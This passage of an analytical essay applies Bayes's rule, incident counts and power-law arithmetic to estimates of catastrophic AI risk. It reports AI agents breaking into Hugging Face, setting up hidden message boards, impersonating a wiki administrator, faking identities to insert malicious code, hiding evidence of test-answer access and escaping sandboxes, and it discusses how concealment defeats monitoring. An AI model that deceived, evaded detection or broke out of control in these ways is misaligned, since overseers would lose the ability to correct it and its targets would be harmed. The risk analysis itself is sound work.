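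The agents' skill in finding and combining unknown flaws is also some evidence that the first step will happen, or will happen sooner. The evidence on the third step is mixed. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible, which suggests that people may notice a loss of control too late. But Hugging Face shut out the remaining intruders within days, and the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its products greatly reduced such attacks in later tests.

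Khlaaf's explanation matters most here, and it could raise or lower the estimate for the third step. If basic precautions would have stopped the agents, people have a practical way to prevent such attacks. But a leading AI company had strong reasons to take those precautions and did not. With the middle step at 60%, lowering the third step from 30% to 25% gives a total of 12%, while raising it to 35% gives 16.8%.

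Someone who revises their estimates for several steps should base each revision on different details of the attack. The agents' willingness to break into another company's servers is evidence about the second step, and OpenAI's failure to notice is evidence about the third. Raising both estimates because the episode was dramatic overall would count the same evidence twice.

### Carlsmith's version of the argument

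The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more careful argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the risk by 2070 into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. His argument concerns systems that are highly capable at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the effects of gaining power over people and their surroundings.

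| Carlsmith's claim | His estimate | Bearing of the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Some evidence, from the agents' skill and persistence |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Very little |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | The most direct evidence, though it depends on how OpenAI trained the models |
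| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Weak, since this was an internal test and did far less harm |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Weak and mixed |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product of Carlsmith's original figures is about 5.1%. Raising the probability of the third claim from 40% to 60% would increase the product to 7.7%, and certainty about that claim would increase it to 12.8%. Carlsmith had already raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022, long before the July attack.

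Even that change may be too large for this attack. Carlsmith's third claim compares how hard it is to build systems that break rules with how hard it is to build systems that do not. The attack shows that a company can build the first kind, but it is little evidence of how much harder the second kind would be to build. The claim is also about systems that people would find attractive to use, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. Sol, which OpenAI did release, is better evidence on this point.

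Splitting a forecast into a long chain of claims can also make the total too low. Someone who doubts the third claim may let that doubt lower their estimate of the fourth, even though the fourth estimate is supposed to assume that the third claim is true. The same doubt then reduces the total twice. Carlsmith's total is also an incomplete forecast of the risk from AI because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as misuse.

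### When there are several incidents

Suppose five incidents each have a likelihood ratio of 2 for the claim about training. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 2⁵, or 32. This would raise the middle step of the simple argument from 40% to about 96%, and the total risk from 9.6% to 22.9%.

Incidents are independent in this sense if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, learning about one would not change the probability of the others. Incidents with a shared cause often aren't independent. Suppose one company makes its agents unusually persistent and trains them on broken tasks. There is a 60% chance that a company would do this if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, and once it does, its agents almost always break out repeatedly. The first incident reveals the practice and has a ratio of 2. The next four were then likely whether or not the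 claim is true, so they add almost no evidence. The combined ratio stays close to 2, which raises the middle step to only 57% and the total to 13.7%.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If each of the four later incidents has a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is about 4.1. The middle step then rises to 73% and the total to 17.6%.

Several of OpenAI's incidents share causes. On 19 July, agents running on a different model from the prototype gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems by using keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. We therefore learn little new from their success about how capable such agents are. We learn more from their willingness to use the material, because it appeared in a second model, although OpenAI trained both.

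Persistence also links the July attack to the model that OpenAI stopped using internally after it escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Techdirt describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On 26 May they began posing as one of its administrators, using an account name that differed from the real one by a single lookalike letter. Agents first set up a message board inside OpenAI that same month, so the two cases may well come from the same tendencies.

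An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute provides more independent evidence because it involved another organisation's containment, so OpenAI's sandbox cannot explain it. According to Techdirt, an agent in a cyber test tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But the agent was still being tested on hacking, so the incident does not rule out that such tests encourage this behaviour.

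Incidents at other companies help show whether the fault is specific to OpenAI. Fiora Starlight, a writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thinks it largely is. Starlight argues that OpenAI trains heavily for the surface behaviour it wants but neglects the model's underlying values, and that Anthropic does better. If so, even a long series of incidents at OpenAI would mostly be evidence about that company's methods. The three breaches Anthropic disclosed at the end of July count against this view, though misconfigured tests may partly explain them.

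Alexander mentions an earlier case at Anthropic that makes it easier to tell the explanations apart. While taking a test, Claude Mythos came across the answers on a misconfigured machine. A tool Anthropic was trying out, which translates a model's internal activity into words, showed the model considering how to hide what it had done. The misconfiguration explains how Mythos found the answers but not why it considered hiding this. However, in another case Mythos got onto the open internet and then posted details of its method on public websites, so the evidence is mixed.

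A shared cause does not always weaken the evidence. Nearly all these developers train agents by rewarding success, and if that is why the incidents keep happening, the shared cause is what Alexander's explanation predicts. The incidents are weaker evidence when they share something incidental to that explanation, such as a single prototype, a faulty sandbox or a hacking test with impossible tasks. A serious violation by a fully trained model doing ordinary work with its usual safeguards on would therefore be stronger evidence than another escape from a hacking test.

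## Surprise, and events that were already expected

Many people who worry about AI had predicted something like the July attack for years. If they were confident in that prediction, the attack should barely have changed their estimates of catastrophe, however serious it was. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by P(E given C) ÷ P(E). Since P(E given C) cannot be more than 1, an event can multiply an estimate by at most 1 ÷ P(E). If someone was 95% sure that such an attack would happen and gave catastrophe a 10% chance, the attack can raise their estimate to at most about 10.5%. Someone whose estimate triples because of the attack must have given it at most a one-in-three chance beforehand.

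Alexander had argued for this attitude in January 2024, in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*. His main example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Someone who thinks the chance of a lab leak causing a pandemic is equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade has an overall estimate of 21.5%. Their estimate for the next decade should rise to about 28% if they learn that COVID was a lab leak, and fall to about 20% if they learn that it was not. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at the higher figure should probably want to ban it at the lower one too.

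He says the same about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States could have worked out from the record of smaller attacks that an enormous one would come every fifty years or so, and spent accordingly. It would then have had no reason to change its spending when the attack came.

### Why a predictable change can be rational

Before the evidence arrives, a person's probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence:

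P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

In the lab-leak example, 21.5% × 27.7% + 78.5% × 19.8% comes to 21.5%, the estimate the person started with. So if an event would raise an estimate, its absence must lower it. Anyone who became more worried because of the July attack should have become slightly less worried during each earlier month without a similar attack.

The principle allows you to predict which way your estimate will probably move, though people often think it rules this out. Carlsmith makes this point in an essay on predictable updating that he wrote soon after the release of GPT-4. Suppose you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. You should be 99% sure that your estimate will rise to 100%. You cannot raise it to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

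His main example concerns GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". They would give catastrophe a 50% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it is not. Their estimate today should be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person will probably become more worried, because their estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points. It also has a 20% chance of falling by 32 points, so the expected change is zero.

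Starting much lower and making the same jump would be a mistake. Suppose that, while GPT-6 is still far off, the person guesses that a frighteningly smart model would raise their estimate only to 20%, and puts the overall risk at 18%. When the model arrives and is as good as they expected, they find it frightening and say 50%. They have learned only what they had already allowed for, so at least one of the 20% and 50% estimates was wrong.

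Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. The original 2021 estimates in his report on power-seeking AI imply a risk of about 8% if the relevant systems are built (5% divided by 65%). When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely someone should think a large increase in their estimate is. Let their current estimate be p, and let q be the chance that it will later be at least 2p. Even if the estimate falls to zero in every other case, the average of the later estimates is at least q × 2p. That average has to equal p, so q cannot be more than one half. In general, the chance that an estimate will grow by a factor of x or more is at most 1/x, so nobody should think it more than 10%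 likely that their estimate will grow tenfold.

The limit is most demanding for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone who moves from that figure to 1% because a new model impresses them has multiplied their estimate by 50,000. They must have given such a good model at most a one in 50,000 chance, which isn't true of anyone who expected it from existing trends. The same applies in reverse to someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe, who should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

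### Surprise and evidence

A large rise in an estimate requires a surprising event, but surprise alone does not justify one. The event must also have been more probable under some of the rival explanations than under others.

Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events in the July attack, including which agent found the credentials and when each of the others joined in. If that sequence had a probability of one in a million whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sequence is no evidence either way. If the probability was three in a million with catastrophe ahead and one in a million otherwise, the ratio is 3, the same as for an event with probabilities of 60% and 20%.

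An event that someone expected can also be evidence. Suppose a person gives a claim a 50% chance, and thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 45% chance if it is false. They then give the event a 67.5% chance overall, but seeing it happen should still raise their estimate for the claim from 50% to 67%.

The attack caught OpenAI officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Their surprise is some evidence about how well OpenAI anticipates what its own agents will do, which bears on whether people would stop a worse attack. It is not evidence about why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI's description of the attack as a rare confluence of events does not settle that question either, because such a confluence can be rare under every explanation.

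### When harm comes, and whether it comes

People who say the attack was predictable usually mean that something like it was bound to happen eventually. Few would have predicted it for July 2026. A person could have been 95% sure that such an attack would happen at some point but only 20% sure that it would happen by that date. The attack should then change that person's view of how fast AI is developing much more than their view of whether AI development will end badly.

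Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 2% chance by 2030 and a further 8% chance between then and 2100. Because of the attack, they expect dangerous agents to arrive sooner, and they change both numbers to 5%. Their forecast for 2030 is now two and a half times as high, but their forecast for the century is still 10%. How much they seem to have changed their mind therefore depends on which forecast is reported.

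The total can also change if there is less time to prepare. If governments and companies would have prevented some of the later catastrophes but cannot act fast enough to prevent earlier ones, this person might forecast 5% by 2030 and 7% afterwards. The extra two points depend on a separate judgement about how quickly institutions can respond.

Carlsmith describes another way worry can grow without any news about how dangerous AI is, using an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will learn that from a sign after the first mile. If there is one, you think there's a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10% in a mile, when you reach the place where the sign would be and don't see one.

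Someone can reasonably expect to become more worried about AI in the same way. They might think that very powerful systems will probably be built and will probably be safe, but that nobody can be sure they are safe until late. Each year of continued progress is then like another stretch of river without a sign. But the passenger's estimate in the example rises by only two percentage points. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps from 10% to 50% has either learned something about the size of the waterfall or never really believed the 10% estimate.

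Carlsmith thinks that people who consider catastrophe unlikely should expect to become less worried over time, as evidence arrives that supports their view. If they keep becoming more worried, that is a sign that their original estimate was too low.

### Two reactions to the attack

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development*. He said this in late July on a podcast for investors, where he also said he was a little surprised more people had not reacted the same way, according to Mynet's *Sam Altman’dan yapay zekâ için “frene basma” mesajı*.

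Alexander found this hard to understand, because Altman has read the literature on AI risk and does not dismiss it. He complained in Astral Codex Ten that Altman had let the attack, "the world's most predictable thing", catch him by surprise. He contrasted Altman with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, who tends to answer such news by saying that he has already lived through it many times in his imagination. Alexander would have trusted Altman more if he had said the same. He allowed that Altman might only have been acting concerned because it was useful, but thought even that would be a small good sign.

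Altman was already worried before the attack. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, describes an interview a year earlier in which Altman said that "no one knows what happens next". He could have a visceral feeling about a risk he already accepted without changing his estimate of it.

Altman's later comments suggest that he did learn something. At a conference in September, he said that the attack had first looked like a security matter but had also revealed a problem with the model's alignment (ECO, *Altman diz que ciberataque à Hugging Face foi o pior incidente*, 2026). This new explanation could justify a higher estimate of the risk. He also stressed how good the models had become and how fast, which is mainly about timing.

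The same is true of his remark on the podcast that the industry may have to pace AI development so that society has time to adapt. Forkast presents this as a reversal, because in 2023 Altman criticised an open letter that called for a pause. But he complained then that the letter missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", which is compatible with supporting a pause later, and he may simply think that the time for one is now closer.

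The other reaction comes from a staff member of an AI safety organisation, who posted *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The writer recalls having put the chance of doom at 5 to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", but now considers serious loss of control "the default path we're on, absent a serious societal response".

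The old figure of about 10% was an overall estimate, while the new one of well over half applies only if society fails to respond, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the overall estimate changed. The writer also thinks it more likely than not that something will push the world off the default path. If the chance of that is 60%, and the chance of losing control otherwise is 80%, the overall risk is 0.4 × 80%, or 32%. That assumes "doom" and "serious loss of control" mean the same outcome, which the writer does not say.

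To go from 10% to 32% because of the attack and what it revealed, the writer must have thought these events at most about 31% likely. That seems true, since the writer had scoffed at the idea that an AI system would decide to escape from a laboratory test while working on a video about Yudkowsky's latest book. The writer also learned that OpenAI was more reckless than expected, and came to think that dangerous systems might be only six months to two years away, which would leave politicians less time to act. For someone with those earlier expectations, a large change is consistent with Bayes's rule.

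Alexander and the Forum writer can therefore both be right about their own estimates. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander accepted that confirming a suspected danger can justify a substantial change in an estimate. But he thought it had been "just barely" plausible that AI systems would never go rogue and hack people. If he gave that possibility a 10% chance, seeing the attack could multiply his estimate of catastrophe by 1.11 at most.

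### The case for changing one's mind late

Alexander's complaint is strongest against people who already accepted the arguments, but even they have a defence. Bayes's rule describes someone who has worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody has done. People can agree with an argument for years without asking what it implies for the near future. In 2022, the Forum writer read Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and found it intellectually convincing, but did little about it because it did not feel real.

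Carlsmith noticed the same gap in himself. In 2023 he read a paper in which researchers had put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. Afterwards he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation too. The paper should not have changed his view, because a friend had predicted such experiments months earlier and he had agreed, but his gut feeling had not reflected that information.

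He compares this with a patient whose doctor tells them, after a scan, that they have months to live. The patient always knew they would die but only now realises it, and what they realise is true. A concrete incident can likewise show people that they never acted on a belief they professed. Someone who put the risk at 10% but lived as though it were zero may notice the mismatch only when 700 agents break into a real company.

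Other people had no estimate to begin with. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied to Alexander's essay on dramatic events that many people have never thought about how often viruses leak from laboratories, or have assumed that scientists are too clever to let it happen. A proven leak would justify a massive change in their views. Alexander's list of exceptions partly covers such cases, since it includes events that reveal a deeper flaw in someone's picture of the world.

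Someone who changes an estimate because it was badly thought out is correcting their prior as well as responding to the attack. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the better figure, rather than keeping it low for consistency. But they should have held the corrected figure in June, before the attack, and it should already allow for the incidents they now expect. If the next predictable escape raises it by the same amount again, they still haven't corrected their prior.

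People can mistake the vividness of an event for insight. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that once on board they will think a crash much more likely. They shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. On AI, he generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he admits that this is a judgement call. Gut reactions can also be too weak. An AI feat that seemed alarming in advance may feel ordinary when it happens in the middle of everyday life.

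To check whether vividness has affected your estimate, you can imagine that in 2025 you had read a dull but accurate summary of the attack and known it would come true. If the estimate you would have given then is close to your present one, the facts explain the change. If you would have said 12% and now say 32%, most of the change came from something other than the facts, and the remaining question is whether you came to understand the risk better or were frightened.

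Comparing incidents also helps. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests, but that story is less gripping than the July attack, in which hundreds of agents conspired on a hidden message board. Someone who changed their forecast after the July attack but not after the Anthropic cases should be able to point to a relevant difference, such as the misconfigured tests.

Reassuring evidence must count too. Carlsmith overheard a worried researcher say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That standard violates conservation of expected evidence. Someone who would have become more worried if OpenAI's agents had kept breaking out under the company's product safeguards should become somewhat less worried after learning that those safeguards sharply reduced the attacks.

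The nervous flyer has a better check than any of these, because they can compare their fear with the safety record of millions of flights. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI agents, so a strong gut reaction to the July attack is harder to dismiss or to trust than a fear of flying.

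## What counts of incidents say about rare disasters

Aviation regulators can calculate how often flights crash because they know the number of crashes and the number of flights. Several public databases count AI incidents, but not how much people use AI. A rising count could therefore mean more danger, more use or more reporting. Most entries also concern harms such as scams and fake images, so even a real rise in these harms may be weak evidence about the chance of a disaster.

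### How the databases collect cases

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit press reports and other documents, and editors group those about the same event under one incident number. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the database and gives the example of incident 3, which combined 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. In mid-November 2026, the highest number on the database's front page was 1828. That entry covers three events from October, in which AI agents being tested by a company called Trajectory Labs interacted with the staff and website of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

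The counts are based on when editors added cases, not when the events happened. Editors added 148 cases between May and July 2026, up from 108 between November 2025 and January 2026 by Atherton's count. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating clusters in the later batch as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 cases concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake election videos there and then worked back through the local news. Several incidents involving AI agents in late July missed the cutoff for the batch.

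Every incident counts once, whatever its severity. A scam that used a fake image of a missing puppy counts as much as a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated.

The MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents all come from the AI Incident Database, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, so the tracker is not a second, independent count. It uses language models to classify the incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents, which is too few to show how reliably a model recognises the rare severe ones.

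The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects its cases automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated news. The OECD does not check the news reports for accuracy and accepts that it probably captures only some cases.

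In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from what the OECD counts. Its hazards include a forecast of job losses in Germany and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse. It counts 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident.

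Automatic sorting also produces errors. One entry combines a cyberattack on the Canadian government with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, and its explanation describes the test as realised harm. The Canadian attack also appears to have a separate entry. Duplicates are likely when a story stays in the news, because the system often treats articles published more than four days after an event as a new case.

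Human editors avoid many of these errors, but they still depend on what becomes public. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, and failed safety guardrails contributed to only 13. The researchers warn that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be over-reported, while design and testing problems may be under-reported because companies have little reason to disclose them. Harms that build up gradually rarely appear, because both databases define an incident as a single event.

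The under-reported cases matter most for forecasting catastrophe. The unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents set up in May 2026 were more relevant to loss of control than thousands of deepfakes, but no database could have recorded them until the company disclosed them.

### A forecast of many more incidents

A 2026 model built at a forecasting hackathon predicts that the AI Incident Database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. Its builders used Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts, and assumed that the expected number of incidents grows by a constant factor each year. They let that factor change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise sharply, and gave recent years more weight. They also scaled up the 2025 figure because many of that year's incidents had not yet been added to the database. Repeated simulations with slightly different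 assumptions gave the range. A second regression divided the total among seven types of risk, of which misuse, misinformation and safety failures grew fastest.

A sixfold rise in five years means growth of about 43% a year, and an elevenfold rise about 62%. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the database had grown by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Five more years at that pace would multiply incidents by 7.6, so the model's forecast is close to an extension of the recent trend.

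The builders tested the model by training it on earlier years and predicting the totals for 2022 to 2024. It did not always beat a simple average of recent years, though it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. Three years is a short test. The builders also used the errors from those years to set the width of the model's range, so those years cannot be used to check whether the range is reliable.

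The model also assumes that incidents are independent, that growth never levels off and that new laws make no difference. Its builders acknowledge that a single person compiled half the reports in the database. If that person stopped work, recorded incidents might fall sharply even though AI systems were no safer. The forecast may still help regulators plan their staffing, but it is weak evidence about catastrophe because it predicts the number of recorded incidents, not their severity.

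### Counts and rates

Suppose that a country starts to record every serious incident involving AI agents. Before seeing the data, an analyst expects about two a year but is very unsure. They can express this as a Gamma(2,1) distribution, which treats their starting view as if they had already seen two incidents in one year. If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, the analyst can update by adding the new incidents to the first number and the new years to the second:

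new average rate = (2 + incidents seen) ÷ (1 + years observed)

After eight incidents in one year, the average is 10 ÷ 2, or 5 a year. It is lower than eight because the prior counts as much as a year of data.

Now suppose that people also used agents five times as much as when the analyst formed the prior. If one unit of use is a year's use at the old level, a rate of 5 incidents a year is 1 incident per unit. The rate per unit has halved from 2, although the yearly rate has more than doubled.

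That quick division exaggerates the improvement, because the figure of 5 a year partly reflects a prior formed when use was low. It is better to count the busy year as five units of use from the start, which gives (2 + 8) ÷ (1 + 5), or about 1.7 incidents per unit, a fall of only a sixth. At the new level of use, the analyst should expect about 8.3 incidents the following year.

A falling rate of incidents per use is evidence that systems are becoming safer or that people are handling them better. But the amount of harm depends on the yearly total, and if each use carries a tiny chance of disaster, growth in use can outweigh a large improvement in safety. For decades, aviation safety improved faster than air traffic grew. McGregor cites an estimate that deaths per passenger mile fell 81-fold after 1970.

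The nearest public substitute for a measure of AI use is the volume of AI news. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is only mild evidence against a rise in harm per use, because the amount of AI news also depends on share prices, elections and product launches. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention while others lose it, so a theme can shrink in the data because editors have moved on to another one.

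### Rates measured in tests

A laboratory test has a known denominator because the testers choose the number of runs. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents cyber challenges 122 times. It found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of these runs, or about 8%, with 19 such actions in all. One was the attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project under invented identities. Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

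The 8% is an average over models that behaved very differently. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute tested seven models, and 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos accounts for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, and the other five models account for none. If the institute ran each model about equally often, Mythos took unsanctioned action in roughly half its runs. An incident database would probably have recorded all this as one case.

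The institute also used a full simulation, where models could not reach anyone real, to test how often they attack targets outside their assignment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary use. In both studies the institute had removed filters that normally block help with hacking, and in the July tests it had deliberately given the agents internet access. The tasks were also about hacking. Multiplying 8% by the millions of tasks that people give AI agents would produce an implausibly large number of break-ins.

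The institute is also uncertain how far the models in the July tests recognised that they were acting against real people. In a simulation, a model may behave worse if it works out that nothing is real, or better if it suspects that someone is watching.

Comparisons between models in the same test are more useful, since the unusual conditions apply to all of them. Astra's rate was 4.6 times Sol's, which is evidence that the problem was growing from one OpenAI model to the next. But the simulation counted only completed attacks, so the rate depends on both how often a model attempted them and how often it succeeded. If Sol made as many attempts as Astra but failed more often, the gap would mostly reflect Astra's greater hacking skill. That would raise an estimate of how much damage a misbehaving agent could do, but barely change the estimate of how often agents misbehave.

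### Whether small events predict large ones

In many fields, events become rarer in a regular way as their severity increases, and earthquakes are the best-known case. If severity follows a power law, the frequency of events at least as severe as x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ, where the exponent a determines how quickly frequency falls as severity increases. Events at least 1,000 times as severe are 1,000 times rarer if a is 1, but only about 32 times rarer (the square root of 1,000) if a is 0.5.

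| Increase in severity | How much rarer with exponent 1 | How much rarer with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | About 32 times |
| 100,000 times | 100,000 times | About 316 times |
| 800 million times | 800 million times | About 28,000 times |

Suppose that AI causes 100 incidents a year that each do at least $1 million of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's lower threshold of $100 billion is 100,000 times as high. With an exponent of 1, an incident that large should happen about once in 1,000 years. With an exponent of 0.5, it should happen about once every three years.

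The last row of the table covers the range from a single death to a global catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people. If 100 AI incidents a year killed at least one person each, an exponent of 1 would imply such a catastrophe every 8 million years, while an exponent of 0.5 would imply one about every 280 years.

The data on AI incidents cannot show which exponent is right. Even with accurate damage figures for 50 large incidents, an estimate of 0.75 would have a 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.96. An event 100,000 times as severe would be about 500 times rarer if the exponent were 0.54, and more than 60,000 times rarer if it were 0.96. The databases also miss small incidents more often than large ones, which makes large incidents look too common and the estimated exponent too low.

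An exponent of 1 or less also makes the theoretical average severity infinite, and the observed average jumps whenever a new record event occurs. The average damage from past incidents would be a poor guide to the future average, because most of the harm would come from a few events larger than any on record.

All this arithmetic assumes that the same process produces small and large events, so that a disaster is an ordinary incident that escalated. Workplace safety specialists have argued about that assumption for almost a century. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with major injuries at the top, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce deaths in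 proportion.

The safety engineer Fred Manuele later objected that nobody could check Heinrich's ratio, since his original records were unavailable, and that minor injuries in American workplaces had fallen faster than serious ones. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, became the standard warning against judging the risk of disaster by counting minor injuries. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant itself was safe. The explosion came from an overfilled tower of flammable liquid, so preventing slips and falls with dry floors and handrails would have done nothing to stop it.

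The triangle has some empirical support. In a 2018 study of more than 25,000 American mining sites, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found that sites with more minor injuries were also more likely to have a death. Badly run sites may have more accidents of every size. The finding supports using small accidents to identify badly run organisations, but it doesn't establish a fixed ratio between small accidents and disasters.

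Most recorded AI incidents resemble the slips and falls. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts expected the most severe harms to come from dangerous capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, competition between developers, concentrated power and sophisticated false information. Only the last has much in common with the typical database entry, so a doubling in the number of celebrity deepfakes should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover.

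A rise in minor robotaxi crashes is good evidence that fatal ones will follow, since both come from the same driving errors. But it gives no reason to expect an event that kills a million people, because a single crash can only kill people nearby.

Unauthorised actions by agents are more relevant to takeover, because the early steps of a takeover would involve the same behaviour. In Atherton's batch, 11 of the 148 cases are in the category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and many of those 11 involve human criminals. Safety engineers use the term "accident precursors" for events that form part of the path to a disaster. A short list of these would be better evidence than a count of all incidents, though it would cover only the early steps.

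### A record without a catastrophe

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, and some people find that reassuring. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for such cases, known as the rule of succession. If an event has not happened in n years, and every possible yearly probability seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it happens next year is:

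1 ÷ (n + 2)

If we count only the four or so years since ChatGPT's release, the rule gives a one in six chance of catastrophe next year and a two in three chance over the next ten years. Both are far higher than almost any forecaster's estimates, because the rule assumes no prior knowledge and so puts the yearly chance at 50% before the first year without a catastrophe.

Someone who starts with a more sensible estimate learns very little from four years without a catastrophe. If their prior is 1% a year, held about as firmly as if they had seen one catastrophe in 100 years, those four years lower it to 1 in 104, or 0.96%. The four years are strong evidence against a risk of 60% a year, but nobody believed the risk was that high. They barely help to decide between 1% and 0.01%, because four years without a catastrophe are at least 96% likely at either rate.

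Growth in use further weakens the record as evidence. Suppose people use AI as much next year as in all previous years combined. If the risk depends on use rather than time, the past record covers only as much exposure as the coming year will bring. Systems are also changing, so past uses may be a poor guide to new ones.

Extinction poses an additional problem because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous its past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and philosophers still dispute how much it should change risk estimates. It matters less for smaller incidents, which leave many survivors to report them.

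A year without smaller incidents could therefore be much better evidence than a year without a catastrophe, provided that people would have noticed them. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to the claim that training leaves some capable agents willing to escape human control. They expect an average of three serious agent incidents a year if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. If incidents arrive independently, the chance of detecting none in a year is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number that people would detect. A quiet year then has very different effects, depending on detection:

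| Share of incidents detected | Chance of a quiet year if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Estimate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 61% | 5% |
| One in ten | 74% | 95% | 34% |
| One in ten if the claim is true, all if it is false | 74% | 61% | 45% |

If people notice every incident, the quiet year almost refutes the claim. If they notice only one in ten, the quiet year lowers the estimate by six percentage points. In the last row, the agents are both dangerous and good at concealment, and a quiet year makes the claim slightly more likely.

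Detection in 2026 was incomplete. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found its three breaches only after reviewing its records. Automatic monitoring also misses ordinary faults, which are not deliberately hidden as a capable agent's actions might be. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

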